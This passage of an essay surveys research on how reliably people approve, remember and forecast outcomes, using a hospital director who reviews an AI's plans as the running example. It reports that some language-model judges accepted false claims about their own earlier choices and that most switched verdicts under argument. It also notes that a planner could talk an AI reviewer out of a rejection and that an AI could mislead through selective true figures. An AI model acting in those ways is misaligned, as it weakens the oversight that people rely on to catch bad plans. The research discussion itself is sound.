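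People repeated their original choice 93% of the time without a swap, but only 57% of the time after one. After a swap, the rate was 83% when they had noticed it and 44% when they hadn't. The gap between those who noticed and those who didn't may exaggerate the effect of not noticing, because people with a weak preference are probably more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently later. The overall fall doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided which choices to swap. At the end, people also rated each face on its own, out of 10. Without a swap, they rated the faces they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected. After a swap, the difference was only 0.2 points.

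So people can make a genuine first choice and still shift towards a false record of it. In the Swedish survey, voting intentions moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false result on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with under 2 millimetres in a control group with unaltered answers. One participant in ten went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other. The headline figure, that 48% were open to switching, is weaker evidence because it includes people who were undecided both before and after.

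Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) found that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to the other party's candidate, at least momentarily. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina.

This effect could mislead an AI that learns from a director's past approvals. Suppose the hospital's records wrongly show that the director preferred moving nurses over building treatment rooms. If the director accepts the record and begins to favour similar plans, their later decisions will seem to confirm the record.

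### People who compare AI answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to the kind of work that AI companies pay people to do. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of answers from an AI and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one answer on a second page, were told that they had selected it, and were asked for their reasons. In four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

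One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer himself as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted the 200 explanations by which answer they described:

| Explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
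| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu then checked it by hand. Of the explanations that weren't objections, 111 clearly described one of the two answers, and 38% of those described the one the person had rejected. A reviewer's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what they approved, at least if they give it while looking at a document that may have changed. If the director says they approved a plan because it protects the wards, they may be describing the version on the screen rather than the one they approved.

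The workers probably had weak preferences about many of these pairs. Their choices matched those of the dataset's earlier annotators only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. People have little reason to remember which of two similar answers they picked. A director who chose a plan with no extra deaths over one with three would probably remember the choice better. Wu's second page also hid the other answer, whereas professional annotation software often keeps both visible.

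Wu then examined how wrong labels affect a reward model, a program that learns from such comparisons to score answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a small model. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Developers usually check the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. For the small model, this share fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. When half the labels were wrong, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, though the scores kept rising.

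This shows that wrong labels can do damage that the usual check hardly detects, but it doesn't show that choice blindness produces wrong labels. The swaps took place after the workers had chosen, so the original labels recorded their actual choices. The danger is greater when a system asks people to confirm or explain an earlier choice and then learns from their answers.

### Can an AI reviewer remember better?

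Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

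This test was easier than the human version because the model's first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state their first choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always rejected the statement, whether or not they had given reasons.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models tested properly in this condition, the median model switched answers 91.4% of the time. This isn't choice blindness, since the choice was reported correctly, but it matters for a veto because a planner that can argue with an AI reviewer after a rejection may get the rejection overturned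 without improving the plan. Stronger models released since then may resist better.

### Noticing without saying so

People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. To complain, a participant in the card trick has to suggest that the experimenter made a mistake or cheated. Participants may go along with whatever they think the study requires, which psychologists call a demand effect. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy in the survey of moral views, where people could say they had misread a statement. Online workers have no experimenter present, but they may worry about being paid. Nine of Wu's participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

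Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, to test whether people notice swaps they don't report. They ran two computer experiments with eight swaps each, one with colour photographs and 41 people, the other with black-and-white faces and 23 people. Participants reported 56% of the swaps in the first and 60% in the second, far more than in the card trick. In both experiments, pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when people had not reported the swap.

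When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs, people identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or 66%. Most of these were swaps of colour photographs, for which people identified 83% of the unreported swaps. For faces they identified 29%, and they also wrongly picked out 9% of the unswapped pairs. People may therefore have missed many of the face swaps, or noticed them and then forgotten. Their pupils widened even for swapped faces that they neither reported nor later identified, but this does not show whether they were aware of the change.

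The explanations were no more reliable when people knew about the swaps. Ten participants in the first experiment never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

A director who notices a change to an approved plan and says nothing lets it through, as does one who misses it. Silence is easier to fix than a failure to notice, because the hospital can ask directly whether this is the plan the director approved and make clear that objecting doesn't mean accusing anyone. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most participants in the original experiment would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. That may be too optimistic, since Vogel reports in a thesis on choice blindness that people still missed false feedback when instructed to detect it.

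People can also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. A director might likewise object to the plan they had actually approved.

### What makes people notice

People seem much more likely to notice a swap if they carefully recall making their choice before they see the swapped card. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 people, but for one of each person's three swaps they left the card face down and held a long interview first. The interviewer led the person back through the choice step by step, asking such things as what they had looked at first and what happened just before they decided, but avoided asking why they had chosen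 the face. People noticed 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after an interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without one.

These figures include swaps that people recognised only at the end of the experiment. When they turned the card over, they noticed 8 of the 25 and 5 of the 48. The interviewer also knew which cards were false, and spent 17 to 45 minutes on a choice that had taken about three seconds. A hospital could not hold such an interview for every decision, but it could ask the director to write down which figures decided the matter before approving a plan. The experiment gives no reason to think the same questions would work as well once the director had seen the altered version.

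People also usually notice more swaps when their preferences are stronger. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. In the survey of moral views, people noticed more reversals of statements they felt strongly about, but still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen the most extreme answer possible. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that a choice's relevance to the chooser made no difference in the young people studied.

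How often people notice a swap also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. We therefore can't apply a single detection rate to hospital plans, and nobody in these studies had spent a week reading about the options. The director would probably notice if builders arrived and the nurses weren't moved, but could much more easily miss a change from three expected deaths to five on page 40 of a plan with the same title.

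The hospital can use software to detect changes instead of relying on the director's memory. The software can save the approved text and compare every later version with it. If the figures have changed, it can halt the plan until the director has seen the old and new ones side by side. The director's written reasons can go into the same file, dated before the approval, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later from whichever version is on the screen.

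## Can people foresee how they will feel about an outcome once they live with it?

The director could come to regret approving the plan even if the hospital carries it out exactly and everything happens as the AI forecast. The page listed a wait, a cost and a number of deaths, but not what it is like to work nights on a ward that has lost two nurses, so the director had to imagine that. Psychologists use the term affective forecasting for predicting how one will feel about a future event. The director's task is harder than most, because the feelings will mostly be other people's.

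People can usually predict whether an outcome will feel good or bad. Coleman (2022) notes in *Affective forecasting*, a review of this research, that people know a pay rise will please them and losing a job will hurt. But they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, an error called the impact bias.

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why people exaggerate how an event will affect their feelings. One is focalism, which means thinking about the event and forgetting what else will be going on. A nurse who pictures the depleted ward doesn't picture her daughter's birthday in the same month. The other is immune neglect, a term from *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998). People are good at making the best of a bad situation, for instance by finding reasons why they never wanted the thing they lost, but they don't notice themselves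 doing this and so don't predict it. Focalism should make people exaggerate the effects of both good and bad events, while immune neglect should apply only to bad ones, because people don't try to feel less happy about good ones.

### Professors and voters

Tenure is a permanent university post, and an assistant professor who fails to get it usually has to leave. Gilbert and colleagues sent questionnaires to current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. The 33 current assistant professors who replied predicted how happy they would be in general, from 1 to 7, at various times after getting or not getting tenure. The former assistant professors, 47 who had got tenure and 20 who had not, rated how happy they were now, up to ten years after the decision.

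| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The current professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among people who had been through it, the difference was about half a point, which chance could explain. Their predictions for the later years were roughly right.

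But only seven people in the sample had missed tenure in the previous five years. The professors who would have minded most may have worked hardest and got it, so those who missed it may never have cared much. To avoid this problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people before and after an event they could not control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. At the polling station, supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, rated their happiness at 5.00 and predicted it would be 4.07 if she lost, but a month after her defeat they reported 5.33.

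These voters had also rated how good a governor Bush would be. They gave him 2.93 out of 7 and did not expect to change their minds, but a month later they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the change.

In the tenure study, the election study and another on romantic break-ups, people overestimated the effects of bad events much more than those of good ones. That fits immune neglect, but another explanation is that the bad events may have mattered more. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ran laboratory experiments with bad news that was easy or hard to explain away. In one, people received a poor personality assessment from either a computer program or a team of expert clinicians. When people predicted how they would feel, they ignored how easily they could dismiss the news.

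### California

In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), Schkade and Kahneman tested focalism with 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life, from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

After an adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, overall life satisfaction differed by only 0.01 points between Californians and Midwesterners. But Midwestern students predicted a gap of 0.57 points in California's favour, and Californian students predicted 0.64. The students were right that Californians were more satisfied with their weather, by 4 points for winter weather, but wrong to expect this to make them more satisfied with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this error a focusing illusion,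 in which people give too much weight to whatever part of a situation has their attention.

The students in this study were predicting how somebody else would feel in circumstances that differed in one obvious way, which resembles the director's task. A director who has spent a morning reading about waiting times may similarly overrate how much a shorter wait will matter to patients who are mainly worried about their diagnosis. Nobody in the study moved house, so it doesn't show that people wrongly predict how moving will affect them.

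### A dispute about the question

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people misread the first question. Having just imagined a lost election, they take it to mean how they will feel when they think about the result. If so, the researchers are comparing a prediction of feelings about the event with a report of general happiness.

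Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. John McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about his victory. Afterwards, those asked how happy they were in general were happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked how they felt about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. In a separate survey, at least three-quarters of the students who had just answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election result.

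Making the question clearer reduced how much students overestimated the effect of a disappointing grade on their happiness, but did not remove the error. Before an exam, students predicted how happy they would be in general if their grade was lower than they expected. Among those asked the usual question, students who then got a lower grade had predicted 4.42 out of 9 and reported 6.36. Another group first said how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Students in that group who got a lower grade had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error about a third as large.

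Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay. The average was 0.37 when researchers asked about the event itself after a delay, and almost zero when they asked about it immediately.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two of the researchers behind the tenure study, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of omitting studies that contradicted them, misclassifying questions, pooling conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoding some results. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the figure near zero to 0.50. In *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies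 rather than applying one rule to all of them. They added that people still overestimated most when the question was about general happiness after a delay.

The rejoinder also included an experiment on how fast a strong feeling can fade. People who had read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted that they would feel bad at a level of 4.92 out of 9 if they read the whole article. Others who read it reported 4.33 immediately afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. A third group read the article, then watched a neutral two-minute video, and reported 2.93.

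Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, but they disagree about how well people foresee their feelings about the event itself. If Levine and colleagues are right, a director can predict fairly well whether they will regret approving a plan. On either view, the director will probably overestimate how much worse life will be for the nurses.

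### Ordinary days and lasting harms

People make smaller errors when predicting their feelings in everyday life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100, then rated their feelings up to nine times during that day. On average, they overestimated pleasant feelings by 3 points and unpleasant ones by 6. When they predicted a whole week, they overestimated unpleasant feelings by 16 points.

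In an earlier meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling concluded that people predict the level of their feelings poorly but can tell what will make them feel better or worse. Moeck and colleagues found a modest version of the same ability. When someone predicted a day 10 points more pleasant than they usually predicted, it turned out about 2.6 points more pleasant than usual. That may be enough for ranking plans, but it is less useful for a veto, which requires the director to judge whether an outcome falls above or below a threshold.

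A director who overestimates how bad an outcome will feel will veto some tolerable plans, which is a fairly safe mistake. But the impact bias can also make the director too lenient. They may approve a plan for a benefit that people soon stop noticing. They may also underrate a mild but lasting harm because, as Coleman argues, people tend to judge how serious a problem is by how bad it feels at first. Coleman's main examples are chronic pain and mental illness, which are harder to adapt to than many physical disabilities because people keep noticing them.

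Suppose one plan moves the nurses' changing room to another building, and another makes every shift slightly more stressful. The move costs the nurses 8 points of satisfaction in the first month, but they get used to it and the loss halves every month after that. The stress costs 2 points a month and never fades. These numbers are invented. Over two years the losses add up to:

- changing room: 8 + 4 + 2 + … ≈ 16 points
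- stress: 24 × 2 = 48 points

A director who imagines the first month will think the changing room is four times as bad as the stress, but over two years the stress is three times as bad as the changing room. An AI that forecasts accurately could show how bad each would be throughout the two years. If it reports only the first month, the director will probably stop the wrong plan, even though everything in its report is true.

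### Living with one plan after comparing several

Showing the director several plans at once can add to the error through distinction bias, which made the ugly loudspeakers seem worth buying. In 2004 Hsee and Zhang studied this bias using several examples, including imaginary book sales. To an author comparing possible sales of 80, 160 and 240 copies, 240 looks much better than 160, but an author who has sold 160 copies has no other result to compare it with. Selling no copies, however, feels like a failure even without a comparison. Hsee and Zhang therefore expected people to exaggerate the differences between 80, 160 and 240 copies but not the difference between 0 and 80. *General Evaluability Theory* treats such mispredictions as part of the same pattern as reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

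Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments with 824 online workers. The experiment about book sales gave the same result as the original. In the other, about copying and pasting 10 or 25 positive or negative words, people who compared the options did not consistently exaggerate the differences. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists no other replication.

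The experiment that replicated is the less direct one, because nobody in it sold any books. It compared people who imagined several results with people who imagined only one. It shows that people's predictions spread further apart when they compare results, but not which predictions are closer to what an author would feel.

A 2003 study described by Coleman gives another reason for caution. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert asked students who were about to be assigned to a dormitory how happy they would be in each one. The buildings differed a lot, and social life differed less. The students based their predictions mainly on the buildings, although they said when asked that social life mattered more.

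Concentrating on what differs makes sense when choosing between plans, but it can be dangerous when deciding whether to veto them, because they may all share a fault. If all three plans close the night clinic, a table comparing them gives the director no reason to think about the clinic.

The director could reduce both problems by comparing plans side by side only on attributes that matter whether or not anybody feels the difference, such as deaths and costs. For attributes that matter mainly as experiences, such as noise in the waiting room, the director should consider each plan separately and imagine an ordinary day under it. The evidence for distinction bias is too mixed to justify hiding the alternatives altogether.

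### Asking people who already live with it

The director could ask nurses at a hospital that has already made the change instead of imagining the depleted ward. In 2009 Gilbert and other colleagues tested such advice with speed dates. Students predicted how much they would enjoy a date more accurately when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed meeting the same person than when they had seen that person's profile and photograph. Most people still expected the profile to be the better guide. A director may likewise ignore a satisfaction score from another hospital and trust their own reading of the plan.

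Knowing someone who lives with an outcome may also help people foresee how it feels. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known a person with paraplegia estimated that such people spend 43% of their time in bad moods and 32% in good ones. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% in bad moods and 53% in good ones.

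The gap between how people expect to feel and how they do feel can be large in health research. Coleman describes a study by Riis and colleagues in which kidney patients on dialysis reported an average mood of 0.7, on a scale from −2 to +2, and healthy people reported 0.8. The healthy people thought their mood would be −0.4 if they were patients. The patients overestimated how they would feel if they were healthy, predicting 1.2, although many of them had presumably been healthy once. The director should therefore ask people about the life they have now, not the one they would have under another plan.

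People's memories of how they felt are no more reliable than their predictions. In another study that Coleman reports, kidney transplant patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100, and it rose by 15. Afterwards they also remembered their life before the operation as much worse than they had rated it at the time. A nurse may misremember life before a reorganisation in the same way, so the hospital needs ratings from both before and after the change.

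This remedy doesn't work when nobody has lived with the outcome. For example, an AI might propose a way of running a hospital that no hospital has tried. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot imagine some experiences until they have had them, and that some of these experiences also change what a person values. Paul calls experiences with both features transformative, and gives having a child as an example. On this view, people cannot decide whether to have such an experience by imagining how they will feel.

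In *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, Mathony and Messerli (2022) tested Paul's claim by sorting the studies Levine and colleagues had collected by whether the experience was transformative. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for others. But only four of the 48 studies counted as transformative. People in such studies can also draw on what they have heard from others, which they cannot do for something entirely new.

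The hospital could give nurses some experience of the plan by trying it on one ward for three months. A simulation would be quicker, and in *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, people who entered virtual-reality scenarios felt less strongly about them than they had predicted. But neither a trial nor a simulation shows how people will feel after living with the plan for years. A trial may even be misleading because everyone knows it can end. Coleman reports that people with a reversible ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, were less satisfied with life than people with a permanent one. Those with a permanent ostomy seem to have adapted better because they could not change their situation. If so, nurses in a trial might complain about a plan they would have accepted if it were permanent.

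### Which verdict should count?

A director who mispredicts people's feelings may still have judged the plan correctly. If later feelings were the standard, damaging someone's kidneys would look almost harmless, because dialysis patients report moods only 0.1 points below those of healthy people. The three patients who die on the wards would not lower the average, since nobody can ask them how they feel. People can also lower their hopes to fit what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preference. An AI that chose plans by how satisfied people would be a year later might find it easier to lower their expectations than to shorten the queue.

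The director's present verdict avoids this problem because they have not yet adapted to anything. It is also the only verdict available when the decision has to be made. But it depends on which parts of the plan they focus on, and they may know very little about life on the wards.

A third possible standard is whether people endorse a decision when they reconsider it later. A year on, the director would look at the original forecast, the rejected alternatives and the reports from the wards, and say whether they would approve the plan again. This is better than asking how people feel, because someone can be content and still think that a decision was wrong. Yet adaptation affects judgements as well as moods. Richards's supporters, for example, had a higher opinion of Bush within a month of losing to him. If Paul is right that some experiences change what people value, the director may also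 be applying different values from those they held when they approved the plan.

Later verdicts can still be informative if the hospital allows for this pull towards acceptance. Suppose, using invented figures, that after a year 90% of directors endorse a good plan, by whatever standard, and 60% endorse a bad one. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the plan was good by only 1.5 (90 divided by 60), while a rejection multiplies the odds that it was bad by 4 (40 divided by 10). Regret is stronger evidence because people feel it despite the tendency to adapt. So a prediction that the director will come to accept a plan they would refuse today is a poor reason for the AI to override the refusal. But the AI should warn the director before they approve a plan it predicts they will regret.

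## Do people have preferences about unfamiliar outcomes before they are asked?

A hospital director may have no preference about some plans before being asked. Suppose the AI proposes that emergency patients wait at home wearing a wrist sensor, and that the hospital calls them in when the sensor shows they are getting worse. No hospital has tried this, and the director has never thought about it. If the director has no view of the plan, then changing the wording or form of the question can change the verdict without distorting an existing preference. Even a perfect presentation would help form the director's view rather than reveal it.

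### Built or uncovered

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argued that people often build their preferences while answering questions about them. He quoted a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thought the third umpire's view best fitted the evidence on preference reversals.

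On this view, people facing an important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decision have no existing list of preferences to consult, so they work out an answer using whatever method suits the task. They may start from a number and adjust it, decide by the most important attribute, or ignore whatever the options have in common. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson called such people "adaptive decision makers" because their method changes with the time available, the complexity of the options and the form of the question.

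The opposing view comes from Charles Plott, one of the two economists who had tried to discredit the reversals with bets. He named it the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but early decisions may not reveal them because people are prone to many biases when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, they make considered choices that reflect their stable preferences. *Preference Discovery* applies the idea to tastes, which people may learn only by consuming things. In its online experiment, people learned but made more errors than the theory predicted.

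In 2008, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson accepted that context affects many choices, but thought that researchers had come to underrate people's lasting dispositions. He thought some of these lie dormant until a suitable option appears. For example, a person can have no opinion about a product that does not exist, and then like it as soon as somebody makes it. Using people's approval to check an AI's plans relies on a very similar claim.

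The three positions predict different things about a director who reviews the wrist-sensor plan:

| Preferences are | First verdict | Later verdicts on similar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Built during the question | Depends on wording, comparisons and order | Follow the first verdict, whatever it was |
| Uncovered by experience | Unreliable | Reach the same answer from any starting point, given enough feedback |
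| Dormant until a suitable option appears | Reliable, if the outcome is concrete enough | Stay the same |

A director whose verdicts are consistent could fit any row. A better test gives people different starting points and then the same experience, to see whether their answers become more similar.

### Prices from social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, began with 55 business students and six products. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an official identification number that has nothing to do with wine or keyboards. The students then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers could lead to a real sale, so both had consequences. These are the average maximum prices for the fifth of students with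 the lowest two digits and the fifth with the highest:

| | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call the influence of such a starting number "anchoring". But over 95% of the students still priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness", because people respond sensibly to differences between options even though the overall level of their answers is arbitrary.

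The students may not have known the products well, so the researchers switched to an unpleasant noise, which 132 people heard for 30 seconds before pricing it. They asked some people whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. In each of nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear a noise, whose length varied. People first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, while those asked about 50 cents wanted 60, and the gap did not close over the rounds. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises.

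Putting people in a market did not remove the anchor's effect either. In groups of six to eight, people bid against each other to be paid for listening. Bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in high-anchor groups stayed well above those in low-anchor groups. Everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, so copying one another only strengthened its influence. For the same reason, members of a hospital board who have all read the same summary of a plan could agree more closely as they discuss it.

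In another experiment, 44 people priced three different noises, each after seeing a new anchor. The anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half of them and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the rest. For the last noise, the first group asked for 45 cents and the second for 63, so the first anchor still affected people's prices more than the one they had just seen.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values. A price outside the range is easy to accept or refuse. Within it, something incidental determines the decision, which then becomes a precedent. In an invented example, two directors both think that preventing a death is worth somewhere between £1 million and £3 million. One first sees a plan that costs £2.5 million per death prevented, and approves it. The other first sees a plan at £1.5 million and rejects it. If both follow their precedents, the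 first director will approve later plans at £1.6 million, £2 million and £2.4 million, and the second will reject all three. An auditor could find each director's record perfectly consistent, although the two started with the same values.

The size of the anchoring effect is much less certain than these experiments suggest. Each row of the table compares two groups of about eleven students. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for common market goods and none for simple lotteries. Other attempts have given mixed results, with a moderate effect on average. A threefold difference in price is therefore a poor guide to how much an anchor would move a director, but anchors probably still have some influence on how people value unfamiliar things.

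In one of the noise experiments, people also ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor changed the payment they had asked for to hear the noise, but not where they ranked it. People may therefore know which of two plans they prefer without knowing whether either is good enough, which is what they must judge when they approve or reject a single plan.

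### Does experience settle it?

The best evidence for Plott's view comes from people who trade for a living, because they have far more experience than half an hour in a laboratory can provide. In a study published in 2003, the economist John List gave visitors to a sports card show one of two collectors' items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of other visitors. Among those other visitors, frequent traders behaved like the dealers, while people who rarely traded almost always kept what they had.

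People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. List also followed some traders over time and found that trading experience itself reduced the endowment effect. In later work the dealers swapped mugs and chocolate bars just as readily, although they did not deal in either.

This is good evidence that experience can remove a bias, even for unfamiliar goods, but weaker evidence that it reveals a preference people already had. Selling baseball cards doesn't teach dealers how much they like mugs, so they probably carried over a habit of treating possessions as things to exchange. Experienced card traders also still valued a package less when it included a few poorer cards.

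Other tests contradicted Plott's view. Sugden and three colleagues gave people repeated, paid experience of risky choices, sometimes in a market. Their choices often still violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. Slovic reports that the reversals between choosing and pricing bets eventually disappeared in some experimental markets, but these markets punished inconsistency harshly. Penalties give people a reason to make their answers agree, and the noise experiments showed that answers can agree with each other even when they are based on an arbitrary first answer.

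Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's division of choices into rational ones, which supposedly need no psychological explanation, and errors, which do. People use blur as a sign of distance, which helps them judge distance correctly on a clear day but makes them overestimate it in fog. Similarly, a director may construct good and bad verdicts in the same way, so a verdict is not wrong merely because the director constructed it.

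Kahneman's later position lies between the two views. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described informally asking people whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost theirs, and whether they would buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who first said they would not replace a lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who were asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and still said so when they considered the lost ticket. Whichever question came first, people tended to end up willing to buy a ticket. With the disease problem about lives saved and lives lost, by contrast, people who noticed their own contradiction were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed more truly theirs.

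This suggests a practical test for the wrist-sensor plan, in which several directors could read two fair descriptions of it in different orders. If they reach the same verdict whichever description they read first, they probably have something like a preference. If their verdict depends on the order, or they cannot choose between their own answers, they may have no settled preference for the AI to follow.

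Even if Plott is right, the conditions he requires are mostly missing here. The director will judge the wrist-sensor plan once, and the results will arrive over years, mixed with the effects of everything else that happens at the hospital. Only Simonson's version gives much reason to trust a first judgment. The stable rankings of wines and annoyances are consistent with his version, but the people ranking them already had experience with wine and with annoyances such as missing a bus.

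### Answers from people who have no opinion

A constructed preference at least draws on something the person cares about. A more troubling case is what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed surveys that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

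On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers four years apart agreed about as much as their answers two years apart. If opinions had drifted gradually, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the issue and the rest answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen later argued that vague questions could produce much of the instability even among people with real opinions. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a clearer question helps only people who have an opinion to express.

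Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, brought this distinction to the ratings that companies use to train AI. They sort answers into four types, and tested the scheme on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI replies from 1 to 100. In 44 cases the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart:

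| Type of answer | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference: the answer depends on which consideration comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 9% |
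| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 2% |

These shares do not show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at contradictory ratings. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why every contradictory rating of a greeting or a thank-you counted as a non-attitude. A director probably cares more about a hospital plan than about a greeting. The constructed type is more relevant to such plans, because the same plan can seem cautious or neglectful depending on how the director looks at it.

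### Testing whether a verdict is a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- over time, by asking the same question again later;
- across wordings, by asking an equivalent question in different words;
- across orders, by showing the same two options the other way round;
- across items, by asking several questions that concern the same value.

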